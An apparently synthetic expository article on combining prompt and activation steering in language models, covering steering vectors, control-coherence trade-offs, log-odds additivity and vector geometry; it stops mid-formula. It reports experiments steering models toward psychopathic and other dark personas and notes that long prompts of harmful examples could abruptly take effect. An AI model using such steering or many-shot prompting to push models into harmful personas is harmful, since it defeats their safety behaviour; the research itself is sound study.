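# Combining steering methods in language models, and whether combinations do better than single methods

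## What the steering methods are and what it means to combine them

Steering a language model means changing its behaviour at run time, after training has finished. The two broad ways to do this are writing an instruction into the prompt, the text the model receives, and altering the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each piece of text. Researchers and developers often combine methods in the same run, either to have a stronger effect on one behaviour or to control several at once. Experimental results are mixed on whether a combination does better than the best single method in it.

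Fine-tuning, the older way to change a model, retrains it and so alters its weights, the stored numbers that stay the same from one conversation to the next. Steering leaves the weights unchanged. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) classifies methods by whether they act on the weights (fine-tuning), the input (prompting) or the activations (steering), and uses the word "steering" only for activation methods. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) uses the word more broadly, to cover both "prompt steering" and "activation steering". This broader usage is more convenient for discussing what happens when the two are combined.

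### Prompts, vectors and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from the ones before it. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (1,600 of them in GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019), and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds the result to the vector. This running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities. Because each layer adds to the stream instead of overwriting it, anything a researcher inserts at one layer carries through to the output.

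In prompting, the user or developer adds an instruction ("answer cheerfully") or a few worked examples to the model's input. This requires few resources and no access to the model's internals, but Ostermann and colleagues note that results can vary widely with the prompt's phrasing and the order of the examples.

Activation steering rests on the hypothesis that models represent many concepts as directions in the residual stream, so that moving the stream along a direction makes the concept more prominent in the text. To find such a direction, researchers usually run the model on texts that show a behaviour and on texts that lack it, record the activations at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

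v = (1/n₊) Σ h₊ − (1/n₋) Σ h₋

Here h₊ stands for the activations on the n₊ texts that show the behaviour and h₋ for those on the n₋ texts that lack it. The result v is a steering vector. While the model generates text, the software replaces each activation h at that layer with

h′ = h + αv

where α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes against the behaviour. In a toy model whose activations hold two numbers, averages of (3, 1) and (1, 2) give v = (2, −1), and with α = 0.5 an activation of (0, 4) becomes (1, 3.5).

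Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, computed a steering vector from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), the standard method in much of the later work, averages the difference in activations over many pairs. Users must also choose the layer, usually one near the middle, and the token positions where they add the vector.

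Feature steering uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to approximate each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set: h ≈ b + Σ fᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is its value on the current token (zero for most features) and b is a constant. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by looking at the texts on which it is active. They can then raise or lower its value, or clamp it to a fixed number c. If the rest of h is unchanged, clamping adds (c − fᵢ)dᵢ to h, so the change is smaller on tokens where the feature's value is already close to c, whereas an ordinary steering vector adds the same amount to every token. Finding features doesn't require labelled pairs, but they have a weaker record as a steering tool. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes SAE steering as harder to evaluate and without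 a clear advantage in comparable settings.

### Control and coherence

Raising α increases control but reduces coherence. Control is how strongly the output shows the target behaviour, and coherence is how fluent, relevant and free of repetition the output remains. Almost every dispute about combinations concerns how much coherence is lost for a given gain in control.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived the shape of this trade-off for a difference-of-means vector, using a much simplified model in which every concept is a separate set of tokens. As α grows, the probability of the target concept rises along an S-shaped curve. The model's cross-entropy, its average surprise at ordinary text, rises in proportion to α² near zero, so small pushes barely raise it but larger ones soon raise it quickly. Most individual tokens gain probability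 at first, peak, and then fall as a few tokens take up most of the probability, which suggests a useful middle range of strengths. The paper also proves a limiting result for a full transformer, the architecture of today's language models. When α is large enough at every token position, the output depends only on the vector and no longer on the prompt.

They checked for these shapes in eleven language models and mostly found them. At α = 200, with a vector for joy, the most probable next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "joyful", regardless of the prompt's topic. Control sometimes weakened at high strength because a punctuation mark became the most probable token and made the words for the concept less probable.

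Coherence can collapse abruptly. *Model vs. User* (2026) reports one setting in which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's coherence fell from 90.3 out of 100 at α = 3 to 28.5 at α = 4 and 11.6 at α = 5. The steering effect barely changed between α = 4 and α = 5. When the same method steered the same model toward the opposing value, coherence was still 91.0 at α = 4. Evidently, no single strength is safe for every vector.

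How researchers measure control depends on the output. If the model picks between fixed answers, they can subtract the logit of the other answer from the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour. For free text, they may use a classifier, a separate model trained to label text by, for example, sentiment. A script can check simple instructions such as "write two sections". *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) used a probe, a small classifier that works on activations, to rate how stormy a passage of fiction had become. Researchers now most often use a second language model as a judge, with a rubric and a numerical scale.

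Coherence is harder to measure. The traditional measure is perplexity, which is computed by running another language model over the text. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that model was in effect choosing among at each step, and a lower number is taken to mean more fluent text. But a phrase that repeats forever is very easy to predict, so a broken text can have a very low perplexity. Careful studies therefore also measure repetition, for example as the share of four-word sequences that occur more than once. Language-model judges catch loops and irrelevance as well as bad grammar, but their scores depend on the judge model's preferences and the wording of the rubric.

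An early result from Turner and colleagues shows why both columns are necessary. They asked OPT, an open model, to continue positive film reviews in a negative tone, and measured control with a sentiment classifier and fluency with perplexity. The steering vector raised the success rate from 17.5% to 43.2% and perplexity from about 9 to 24. A prompt reached 30.7% with a perplexity above 53. The success rate alone would not show that the vector more than doubled perplexity, or that the prompt damaged fluency far more.

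Some benchmarks reduce several measures to one score. AxBench, which tests steering toward hundreds of concepts, has a judge rate each answer from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, fluency and relevance, then takes the harmonic mean of the three ratings. The lowest rating has the most effect on this mean, so ratings of 2, 2 and 0.5 give 1.0, while their ordinary mean is 1.5. A single score makes ranking easy, but it doesn't show whether a combination scored higher by expressing more of the concept or by doing less damage to fluency and relevance.

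### Three kinds of combination

"Combining steering methods" covers experiments that have little in common.

Hybrid steering combines a prompt and an activation intervention that target the same behaviour. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) combines a steering vector with a system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, to bring a model's answers closer to those of a given country's population. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same combination to steer personality traits.

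Several activation interventions can also be used together to steer one behaviour. *First-Order Steering* (2026) describes one such method, Feature Guided Activation Additions, which selects SAE features and merges them into one steering vector. Adding two vectors at the same layer and positions is equivalent to adding their weighted sum, so the result is arguably just a better-built single vector. Interventions at different layers are more clearly combinations, as are clamped features, which change the activations by an amount that varies by token.

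Finally, several vectors can each steer a different behaviour, for instance one for formality and one for optimism. This is what composition usually means, and the main worry with it is interference, where one intervention weakens, distorts or overrides another. Ostermann and colleagues list interference among the field's open problems and name non-perpendicular vectors as one source.

### Why people stack methods

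The best-documented reason to combine methods is that single methods fail, and may fail on different inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) built vectors for 40 multiple-choice datasets, each usually about one trait or attitude, and applied them to two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. They varied the strength from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the slope of the logit difference, which is positive if the vector works. In several datasets nearly half the questions had a negative slope, meaning that adding the vector for a behaviour made the model less inclined to choose the answer that shows it. Tan and colleagues call such inputs anti-steerable. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested the Llama model on 36 datasets and found that the vectors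 helped on average, but that about a third of all samples moved the wrong way, with a range from 3% to 50% between datasets.

These figures count only the sign of the shift, so a question on which the vector did almost nothing can weigh as much as one on which it reversed the answer. The test format is also part of the problem. Tan and colleagues balanced the letters A and B when they built the vectors, but the vectors still worked better when the desired answer was under one particular letter, which differed from dataset to dataset. Both studies scored a single answer token on models that are now old, and the rate of backfiring could well be different in long answers from newer models.

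It still seems fairly certain that some vectors are unreliable for deeper reasons. Braun and colleagues found that a vector works poorly when it averages individual differences that point in scattered directions, because the average then represents none of them well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis on the same data, concludes that a single straight direction is too simple to describe many behaviours.

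The unreliability of single methods is a reason to combine them only if the second method succeeds where the first fails. There is some evidence that prompts and vectors complement each other in this way. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared them by type of behaviour. On personality traits, vectors scored 90.8 and prompts to Llama 3.1 8B scored 87.9, while on imitating public figures, vectors scored 51.4 and prompts 89.1. A possible explanation is that a vector can strengthen a disposition the model already has but cannot easily supply knowledge that is not active in the context, whereas a prompt that names the person brings that knowledge in. However, these scores are averages over categories, and in a category where the prompt is far ahead, the vector may have nothing to add.

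The case is weaker for pairs of vectors. Braun and colleagues built vectors for the same behaviour from seven prompt formats and found cosine similarities as low as 0.07 (nearly perpendicular). Yet the vectors tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets, so vectors that point in different directions may still share weaknesses. Tan and colleagues tested vectors in conversations with an added instruction for or against the behaviour. Most vectors carried over reasonably well, but on average they lost some of their effect, especially in Qwen. A vector tuned without a prompt may therefore need retuning when used with one in a hybrid.

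A second reason to combine methods is that damage grows faster than steering strength. Under the α² law, if a push of strength 1 raises cross-entropy by one unit, a push of strength 2 raises it by four. Two pushes of strength 1 from different methods would raise it by only two, provided that their damage simply adds. This is an inference from the law of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, who studied one vector at a time. It fails if the two vectors point the same way, because two pushes of strength 1 are then a push of strength 2 and raise cross-entropy by four units. The law also holds only when α is near zero, and it can't be applied to a prompt, which has no α. The idea is therefore only a hypothesis, though a reasonable one for dissimilar methods.

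Turner and colleagues point out that a vector's weight can vary continuously, whereas a token is either in a prompt or not. A hybrid could therefore use the prompt to specify the behaviour and the vector's weight, α, to set its strength. This works only over a limited range of α, because at extreme values the output stops depending on the prompt.

The most obvious reason for composition is that real uses call for several properties in one reply. A medical assistant, for example, may have to be warm and cautious in the same answer. Turner and colleagues imagined a model trained on the writing of eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. None of its training text was both eloquent and mathematical, so they speculated that two simultaneous interventions might elicit such prose even if no prompt could. Current chat models hardly need a steering vector to write eloquently about mathematics.

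### Three tests of a combination

A claim that a combination "outperforms" single methods can mean at least three things. In an example with invented numbers, someone steers a model toward cheerfulness, and a judge rates control and coherence from 0 to 100.

| Setting | Control | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 10 | 95 |
| Prompt alone | 40 | 90 |
| Vector alone, α = 2 | 35 | 91 |
| Prompt and vector, α = 2 | 55 | 80 |
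| Vector alone, α = 4 | 60 | 80 |

The weakest test is whether the pair beats each part at the same settings. It does, with 55 against 40 and 35. This is useful to a developer who already has the prompt in place and is deciding whether to add the vector. It cannot show that combining was necessary, because the pair also steered more strongly than either part, which reduced coherence.

A stricter test is whether the pair beats the better single method, after tuning, at equal coherence. The pair fails this test because the vector alone at α = 4 reaches 60 with the same coherence of 80. This comparison matters most for choosing between methods, and a fair version would also try stronger wordings of the prompt.

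Heyman and Vandeputte show how to run such a comparison. They search for the strength that brings a vector to a chosen level of coherence, and interpolate between the nearest settings to estimate the control at that point. The chosen level greatly affects the result. On three undesirable traits in Qwen2.5-7B, prompting scored 71.6. An ordinary difference-of-means vector scored 34.8 at the same coherence as prompting, and 74.8 when they let coherence fall to 80.

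An alternative is to set a minimum score for fluency and adherence to the prompt. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports each method's largest effect among the steering strengths at which both scores exceed 85 out of 100. On emotion steering, raising the minimum from 75 to 90 reduced CAA's measured gain by 94 percentage points but left another method's unchanged. Because the choice of minimum can affect which method wins, a curve of control against coherence is more trustworthy than a single point on it.

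The third test is whether the pair's effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects. In the table, the prompt adds 30 points to the unsteered score and the vector adds 25, for a sum of 55. The pair adds only 45, so it fails this test too. This test is independent of the one at equal coherence. If the pair had scored 62, for example, it would have beaten the tuned vector but still fallen short of the sum.

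When effects are measured in percentages, a combination of two steering methods can appear to exceed the sum of its parts even if the methods do not interact. Because control follows an S-shaped curve, two equally strong methods might each raise a behaviour from 2% to 12% alone but raise it to about 48% together, a gain of 46 points when the separate gains add up to 20. Near the top of the scale, a combination can appear to fall short of the sum because nothing can exceed 100%. Measuring effects in log-odds, a scale on which independent pieces of evidence add, removes this distortion.

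All three tests assume that each part of a combination targets the same behaviour as the whole. If one vector is for formality and another is for optimism, neither targets both properties, so the pair will almost automatically beat either vector alone at producing both. The informative questions are then how much of its solo effect each vector keeps when the other is present, and whether the pair does better at equal coherence than a single prompt that asks for both properties.

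## How the effects should add in theory

Prompts and steering vectors both change how probable a given behaviour is. The most developed theory of how their effects combine comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They describe a language model as having a degree of belief in a concept, such as a psychopathic persona, and treat examples in the prompt and steering vectors as two ways of changing that belief. On their account, the two changes add when measured in log-odds. The combined effect of two steering vectors depends on the angle between them.

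### Examples as evidence, vectors as a shifted prior

Let p be the probability that an answer shows the behaviour, c the concept behind it, and c′ the absence of that concept. The odds o are p/(1 − p). By Bayes' rule, the odds after a prompt x are the odds beforehand multiplied by a ratio: how probable the prompt is under c, divided by how probable it is under c′. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

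log o = log [p(c)/p(c′)] + log [p(x|c)/p(x|c′)]

The first term is the prior, the model's initial leaning, and the second is the evidence in the prompt. The S-shaped function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns log-odds back into a probability, so p = σ(log o). The paper uses two sign conventions for σ, and with this one, a higher log o always means a higher p.

The prompts contain N worked examples, each a question followed by the answer that the target persona would give. Earlier work on long prompts found diminishing returns from adding examples. The model's surprisal at the nth example, above some floor, falls roughly as A/n^α, where A is a constant and α lies between 0 and 1. The sum over N examples is about A·N^(1−α)/(1−α), so Bigelow and colleagues model the evidence as γN^(1−α), where γ = A/(1−α). If α is 0.5, four times as many examples supply twice as much evidence. This α is not the steering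 strength, which they write as m.

The vector's term follows from the hypothesis that concepts are directions in the activations. Suppose a linear classifier can read the concept from an activation h, so that log o = w·h + k, where w is the classifier's direction and k a constant. Replacing h with h + mv adds m(w·v) to the log-odds. The product w·v is a fixed number, a, so the shift is a·m whatever the prompt contains. Because the shift does not depend on the prompt, Bigelow and colleagues call it a change in the prior. The full formula is

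log o = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where b is the log-odds with no examples and no steering, and a is the amount that each unit of strength adds. In the ideal case a would equal the squared length of the concept's direction. Real steering vectors only approximate that direction, so they estimate a, b, γ and α from data.

Calling the vector's effect a "prior" is an interpretation. A fixed amount of extra evidence would also add a constant to the log-odds, so a good fit supports the claim that the effects add but doesn't show that the vector changes the prior.

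The formula predicts how many examples it takes before the behaviour becomes more likely than not. At that point p is 0.5 and log o is 0, so γN^(1−α) = −(a·m + b), and the crossover point is

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

With the invented constants a = 1, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the crossover without a vector comes at 4² = 16 examples. Steering lowers it to 9 at m = 1, 4 at m = 2 and 0 at m = 4, and raises it to 25 at m = −1. A small change in steering strength can therefore flip the behaviour when the prompt has already brought the model near the boundary. Bigelow and colleagues think this matters for safety, because a long prompt full of harmful examples could suddenly start to work.

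The formula also makes the two methods interchangeable, because more examples alone or a stronger vector alone could reach any log-odds that the pair reaches. Additivity alone therefore gives no reason to expect a combination to beat a well-tuned single method at equal coherence. Such an advantage has to come from the single methods' limits or side effects, such as a prompt with no room for more examples or a vector already near the strength at which the text breaks down.

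### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B with five sets of 1,000 questions, each asking whether a statement is something the model would say. Each set covered one persona: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism or the belief that life has no meaning. The persona's answer was "yes" to half the questions and "no" to the other half, so a general tendency to agree would not be mistaken for adopting the persona. They tested every combination of 25 example counts, from 0 to 128, and 29 steering strengths. For each combination, they averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 random sequences of examples. They then fitted the four constants to the resulting 725 averages per persona.

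To check predictions on unseen data, they repeatedly left out about three neighbouring strengths, fitted the formula to the rest, and predicted the missing cells. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 over the five personas and was 0.97 for the crossover points. They also checked two other models. The correlation for Qwen-2.5-7B was 0.98 on the whole grid and 0.91 on the crossover points, and for Gemma-2-9B it was 0.97 on both.

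In another task, unrelated to personas, the model had to label the sentiment of sentences from financial news after the researchers had permuted the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative". The model needed many more examples to learn the new labels, but the formula still predicted its behaviour with a correlation of 0.96. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that the model readily claims anyway, such as an interest in science.

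These correlations are impressive for a formula with four constants, but they somewhat overstate how well it fits. Much of each grid is flat, near 0 or 1, where any S-shaped curve would match, and most of the held-out strengths lay between strengths used for fitting. The crossover points are a harder test because the probability changes fastest there. Even there, a modest interaction between prompt and vector could go unnoticed in a correlation of 0.97. The results support approximate additivity over a moderate range but don't rule out an interaction.

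The tests were also limited in scope. Nearly all used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, although Llama-3.1-70B gave a held-out correlation of 0.98 too, and took on the personas after only a few examples. All the vectors came from one method, CAA averages, and worked well at only one layer or a few. Steering had no clear effect in phi-4-mini, another small model.

The theory also treats each concept as either present or absent. But many real behaviours are closely related to several others. *Stories in Space* (2026) gives an example from a study of emotions in stories, where steering toward sadness also changed the model's belief in anger.

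### Where the addition breaks down

The formula held at strengths from −3 to 3 for the three "dark" personas, but only from −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two. Outside these ranges, the probability drifted back toward chance (0.5), even when the prompt contained many examples.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, extended the vector's term to cover this collapse. Their idea is that training leaves a model able to process only a certain region of activations reliably, and that a large push moves the activation out of it. They write the log-odds as

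log o = (a·m + β)·D(m) + b

where β is the contribution of the unsteered activation, b is now a constant offset, and D(m) is a decay factor that is close to 1 for small pushes and falls toward 0 for large ones. At low strength this is the same straight line as before. They fitted the curve to Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B on a psychopathy test, a power-seeking test and ten AxBench concepts, and it explained more than 95% of the variance in most settings. With different decay constants for positive and negative strengths, however, the curve has as many as nine adjustable constants, so a close fit is weaker evidence than it sounds.

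D(m) multiplies β as well as a·m, and β includes the prompt's effect on the activation. If D(m) fell to 0.5, a prompt that had added 2 log-odds would add only 1. An overly strong vector would therefore stop adding to the log-odds and would also shrink the prompt's contribution. Xu and colleagues did not vary the prompt, so this is only an implication of their equation, but it agrees with the drift toward chance that Bigelow and colleagues saw with long prompts.

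For the effects to add, the vector must also stay in place. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models records of coin tosses and added a vector that made heads seem more or less common. When they added the vector at every position, it acted as a constant offset that further evidence did not remove. When they added it only once, at the last positions of the record, Llama-3.1-8B retained at most 12% of the effect after sixteen new tosses, and Qwen3-8B at most 24%. They retained 42% and 43% of the effect of real tosses. A neutral passage of the same length left the vector's effect in place, so the loss came from the new evidence rather than the added text. The larger Qwen3.8-27B, which has a different architecture, retained the effect of a one-time addition about as well as that of real evidence.

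The term γN^(1−α) describes worked examples, whereas a typical hybrid uses an instruction. One could replace the term with a constant for the instruction and still add the vector's a·m, but the tests on examples don't establish that this is valid. Li and colleagues found that the two kinds of prompt can behave quite differently. When they told models to assume a certain probability of heads and then asked for the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses, no model revised its estimate after seeing new tosses. The instruction acted as a rule, and no number of examples is equivalent to a rule. One can't simply treat an instruction as another steering vector either. Heyman and Vandeputte show that this would require the instruction to act along a single direction with the same strength on every token, and its strength varies from token to token.

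### Why the scale matters

Suppose a prompt and a vector each raise the log-odds of a behaviour by 2 and don't interact. The table shows the resulting probabilities for three baselines.

| Baseline | One method | Both | Sum of separate gains | Gain from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.39 |

The pair seems to show synergy from a baseline of 0.10 and sharply diminishing returns from 0.60. For two equally strong methods, the gains in probability add exactly only if each method alone brings the probability of the behaviour to 0.5. The pair gains more than the sum of the separate gains if each method alone leaves the probability below 0.5, and less if each takes it above 0.5.

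A fair test of interaction therefore needs four measurements: neither method, each one alone, and both. Writing L for the log-odds in each condition, the interaction is

I = L(both) − L(prompt) − L(vector) + L(neither)

which is 0 when the methods simply add. This also works for fixed-answer experiments with a system prompt in place of examples. Suppose the probabilities are 0.10 with neither, 0.45 with each alone and 0.80 with both. In percentage points the effects add perfectly, 35 and 35 making 70. In log-odds, I is −0.41, so the pair falls short.

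Log-odds magnify small errors near the ends of the probability scale. For example, probabilities of 0.990 and 0.995 differ by half a percentage point but by 0.70 in log-odds. Converting a judge's score from 0 to 100 into log-odds also has no clear justification, because the score isn't a probability.

Averaging over questions can also make two methods look strongly synergistic, even in log-odds, when their effects add exactly on every question. Suppose half the questions in a test start at −4 log-odds and half at +4, so that the average probability is 0.50. If each method alone adds 2 log-odds to every question, it raises the average only to 0.56, which is 0.23 log-odds above the start. Together the methods add 4 and raise the average to 0.75, which is 1.10 above the start and far more than the sum of their separate effects. Computing I for each question before averaging avoids this problem.

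Questions differ in their response to steering as well as in their starting points. According to the formula, a vector should add a·m to the log-odds on every question, but it lowered the log-odds on the questions Braun counted as anti-steerable. The two findings are compatible because Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over many prompts and say that their formula describes averages best. The formula may predict a model's overall rate of a behaviour well and still fail on a particular question.

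### The geometry of two vectors

When two vectors act at the same layer and positions, the model receives only their sum. Let u₁ and u₂ be vectors of length 1 with an angle θ between them, and let α₁ and α₂ be their strengths (α is again a steering strength from here on). The total push is α₁u₁ + α₂u₂. To find how far it moves the activation along the first direction, take its dot product with u₁. Since u₁·u₁ = 1 and u₁·u₂ = cosθ, the result is

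movement along u₁ = α₁ + α₂cosθ

The dot product of the push with itself gives its squared length, so

total length = √(α₁² + α₂² + 2α₁α₂cosθ)

The movement along u₁ indicates how strongly the push steers the model toward the first behaviour. The push's total length is a rough guide to the damage, since cross-entropy rises with the square of that length when the push is small. Both vectors in the table have a strength of 4. The last column gives the total length needed to restore a movement of 4 along each direction, 4√(2/(1 + cosθ)).

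| cosθ | Movement along each | Total length | Length for a movement of 4 along each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 5.66 | 5.66 |
| 0.3 | 5.2 | 6.45 | 4.96 |
| −0.3 | 2.8 | 4.73 | 6.76 |

With perpendicular vectors, each behaviour gets its full movement of 4, but the combined push is 41% longer than either vector alone. At a cosine of 0.3, each vector adds to the other's effect, so a user who leaves the strengths unchanged will overshoot. At −0.3, each cancels 30% of the other's effect, and restoring the lost movement takes a push whose squared length is 43% greater than in the perpendicular case. Combining opposed behaviours therefore takes a longer push, and combining overlapping ones takes a shorter push.

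Overlaps of this size occur in practice. *ORBIT* (2026) reports cosines of −0.45 between vectors for a concise and an expert tone and 0.46 between those for a casual and an empathetic tone. If the concise and expert vectors were both added at strength 4, the net movement along each vector would be 2.2. *GEMS* (2026) uses three vectors with pairwise cosines between 0.74 and 0.87, so each mostly repeats the other two.

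*ORBIT* notes that raw steering vectors differ in length, that which one is longest varies by layer, and that a long vector can dominate the sum. For example, if one vector has length 10, the other has length 2 and their cosine is 0.3, the long vector moves the activation by 3 along the short one's direction, which is more than the short vector's own 2. Scaling both to length 1 before adding them prevents this, though equal lengths don't guarantee equal effects on behaviour.

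The cosine between two directions should also be compared with the cosine between two estimates of the same direction, which is rarely 1. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) makes this comparison for emotion vectors in a speech model, using directions built from two separate groups of speakers. Anger had a cosine of 0.65 with itself across the groups and 0.60 with surprise, so the two emotions were barely distinguishable. For sadness, the cosine with itself was 0.58 higher than the cosine with the most similar other emotion. The size of this margin separated the emotions that steering could produce from those it could not.

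In the equation of Xu and colleagues, adding a steering vector changes the log-odds of a concept by the vector's dot product with the direction from which the model reads that concept. A second steering vector therefore leaves the first behaviour unchanged if it is perpendicular to the first behaviour's reading direction. That direction may differ from the first steering vector, so two steering vectors that are perpendicular to each other can still interfere, even in a completely linear model.

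The damage has a similar refinement. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, each unit of steering strength adds an amount M(z) to the logit of token z, up to a constant shared by all tokens. M(z) is larger for tokens that are more probable in contexts with the concept than in contexts without it. Two vectors add α₁M₁(z) + α₂M₂(z), so their effects on the log-odds between any two tokens add exactly. Their theorem on cross-entropy covers one vector, but the same expansion for two small pushes gives a cost, averaged over contexts, of

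½[α₁²Var(M₁) + α₂²Var(M₂) + 2α₁α₂Cov(M₁, M₂)]

The covariance plays the role of cosθ. The combined damage from two vectors equals the sum of their separate damages if they promote unrelated tokens, exceeds it if they promote the same tokens, and is less than it if they promote opposite ones.

### Two vectors for the same behaviour

The geometry also suggests when combining two vectors for one behaviour might work better than using the better one alone. If two vectors of length 1 are imperfect estimates of the same direction, and each moves the activation equally far along it, then an equal mixture scaled back to length 1 moves it √(2/(1 + cosθ)) times as far, where θ is the angle between the vectors. This factor is 1.41 for perpendicular vectors, 1.24 at a cosine of 0.3 and 1.03 at 0.9. The mixture moves the activation further because the parts of the vectors unrelated to the behaviour partly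 cancel, while the shared part adds up.

If coherence depends only on the length of the added vector, such a mixture would pass the strict test of beating the better single method at equal coherence, provided the two vectors are about equally good. Adding a poor vector to a good one can easily make the result worse than using the good one alone. For example, if the second vector is perpendicular to the first and has no effect on the behaviour, the equal mixture keeps only 71% of the first vector's effect at the same length.

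### Averages and larger sets

Some methods average their vectors instead of adding them, to keep the push from growing. For n perpendicular vectors of length 1 and a strength of α, the averaged push is (α/n)(u₁ + … + uₙ). Its movement along each direction is α/n. Its squared length is n(α/n)² = α²/n, so its length is α/√n. With four vectors and a strength of 4, the push has length 2 and moves each behaviour by 1. A single vector at the same strength would give a push of length 4 and move its behaviour by 4, so averaging cuts each behaviour's movement by 75% but the push's length by only half. Adding the four vectors at full strength keeps a movement of 4 for each behaviour but lengthens the push to 8.

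If researchers average four vectors and find each behaviour weaker than it was alone, dilution alone may explain the result. If they add four vectors at full strength and the text deteriorates, the cause may be that the combined vector is twice as long as a single one. To isolate interference, researchers need to compare the combination with single vectors at matched movement or matched length.

Overlap between the vectors reduces the dilution. If every pair of vectors has the same cosine r, averaging them produces a movement of α(1 + (n − 1)r)/n along each direction. For three vectors with r = 0.8, roughly the situation in *GEMS*, this is 87% of α. But the combined push then points mostly toward what the behaviours have in common, and little of it distinguishes them.

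A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, and sparse autoencoders usually learn many more features than that, so some features must overlap. *Structural Instability of Feature Composition* (2026) measures the overlap between two groups of features by the cosine between the two closest directions, one from the span of each group. These directions can be nearly parallel even when the groups have no features in common, so two behaviours that use different features may still interfere.

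### Non-linear layers

This geometry describes the activation at the point where the vectors are added, but the later layers are not linear, so the effects may not add there. For example, a neuron might output x₁ + x₂ − 5 when that number is positive and 0 otherwise, where x₁ and x₂ are the movements along two perpendicular directions. A push of 4 along either direction alone leaves the output at 0, but both pushes together raise it to 3. A real model has very many neurons with roughly this kind of threshold, and the extra output may help either behaviour, harm it or do something unrelated.

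Taimeskhanov and colleagues split the effect of steering at one layer into two parts. The model computes its final logits from h + αv + R(α), where αv is the scaled steering vector and R(α) is everything the later layers do in response. The simple geometry covers only αv. The later layers' responses to perpendicular vectors can still overlap, so experiments have to measure how well perpendicularity prevents interference in practice.

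Normalisation also causes interference. Before each block and before the final logits, the model rescales the activation to a standard size, so a push in one direction shrinks everything else. Suppose the unsteered activation has length 10 and is perpendicular to both vectors. A single push of 4 is 0.371 times the total length. After a second, perpendicular push of 4, the first is 0.348 times the total length, a loss of 6%. With pushes of 10, the loss is 18%. Two perpendicular vectors may therefore interfere noticeably at high strength even if they barely interfere at low strength.

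## Whether prompts and steering vectors act on the model in the same way

A prompt and a steering vector can have additive effects on the log-odds of a behaviour whether or not they act through the same mechanism inside the model. Whether they share a mechanism affects how much can be gained by combining them. If the vector only repeats what the prompt already does, adding it should be like wording the prompt more strongly, with the same failures and side effects. If the mechanisms differ, each method may work where the other fails.

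### Identical states and similar states

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that steering almost never produces exactly the same activations as any prompt. Prompts are sequences of discrete tokens, so they reach only scattered points in a continuous space of activations, and a steered activation would have to land exactly on one of these points. In a transformer built from smooth functions, the squared distance between a steered activation and a given prompt's activation is an analytic function of the model's weights (it equals its own Taylor series near every point). Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. Mishra and colleagues rule out the first case, both for random vectors and for the usual difference-of-means vectors. Even a vector designed to match another prompt's activation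 at one token almost surely fails to match it at the next.

They offer this as a reply to Bigelow and colleagues, whose belief account they call a useful abstraction that doesn't hold inside the model. But the two results are compatible. In the linear account, the log-odds of a concept depend on the activation h only through the product w·h, and infinitely many activations give the same product. A prompt and a vector can therefore change the target behaviour equally while leaving the rest of the activation different.

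The theorem also concerns exact equality, a very demanding standard. It builds on an earlier proof that two different prompts almost surely never produce identical activations, but two paraphrases of an instruction usually have much the same effect. Stacking depends on how close a steered activation can come to a prompted one, which Mishra and colleagues leave open. Their proof also doesn't cover quantised models, which round their numbers, although their experiment on one such model agreed with it.

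### A prompt as a change that varies by token

Heyman and Vandeputte measured this difference by treating the prompt itself as an activation intervention. They first had a model answer a question with an instruction in the prompt, for example to be sycophantic. They then fed the same answer through the model without the instruction and compared the activations. At a given layer, the prompt's effect on token i of the answer is

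Δᵢ = hᵢ(with instruction) − hᵢ(without instruction)

Δᵢ varies in length from token to token, unlike an ordinary steering vector. In Llama-3.2-3B, the sycophancy instruction strongly changed the activations at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn toward or away from flattery, but barely changed them at many other tokens.

Their prompt steering replacement (PSR) models keep an ordinary vector's single direction but let the strength vary:

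hᵢ′ = hᵢ + α·λ(hᵢ)·v, where λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

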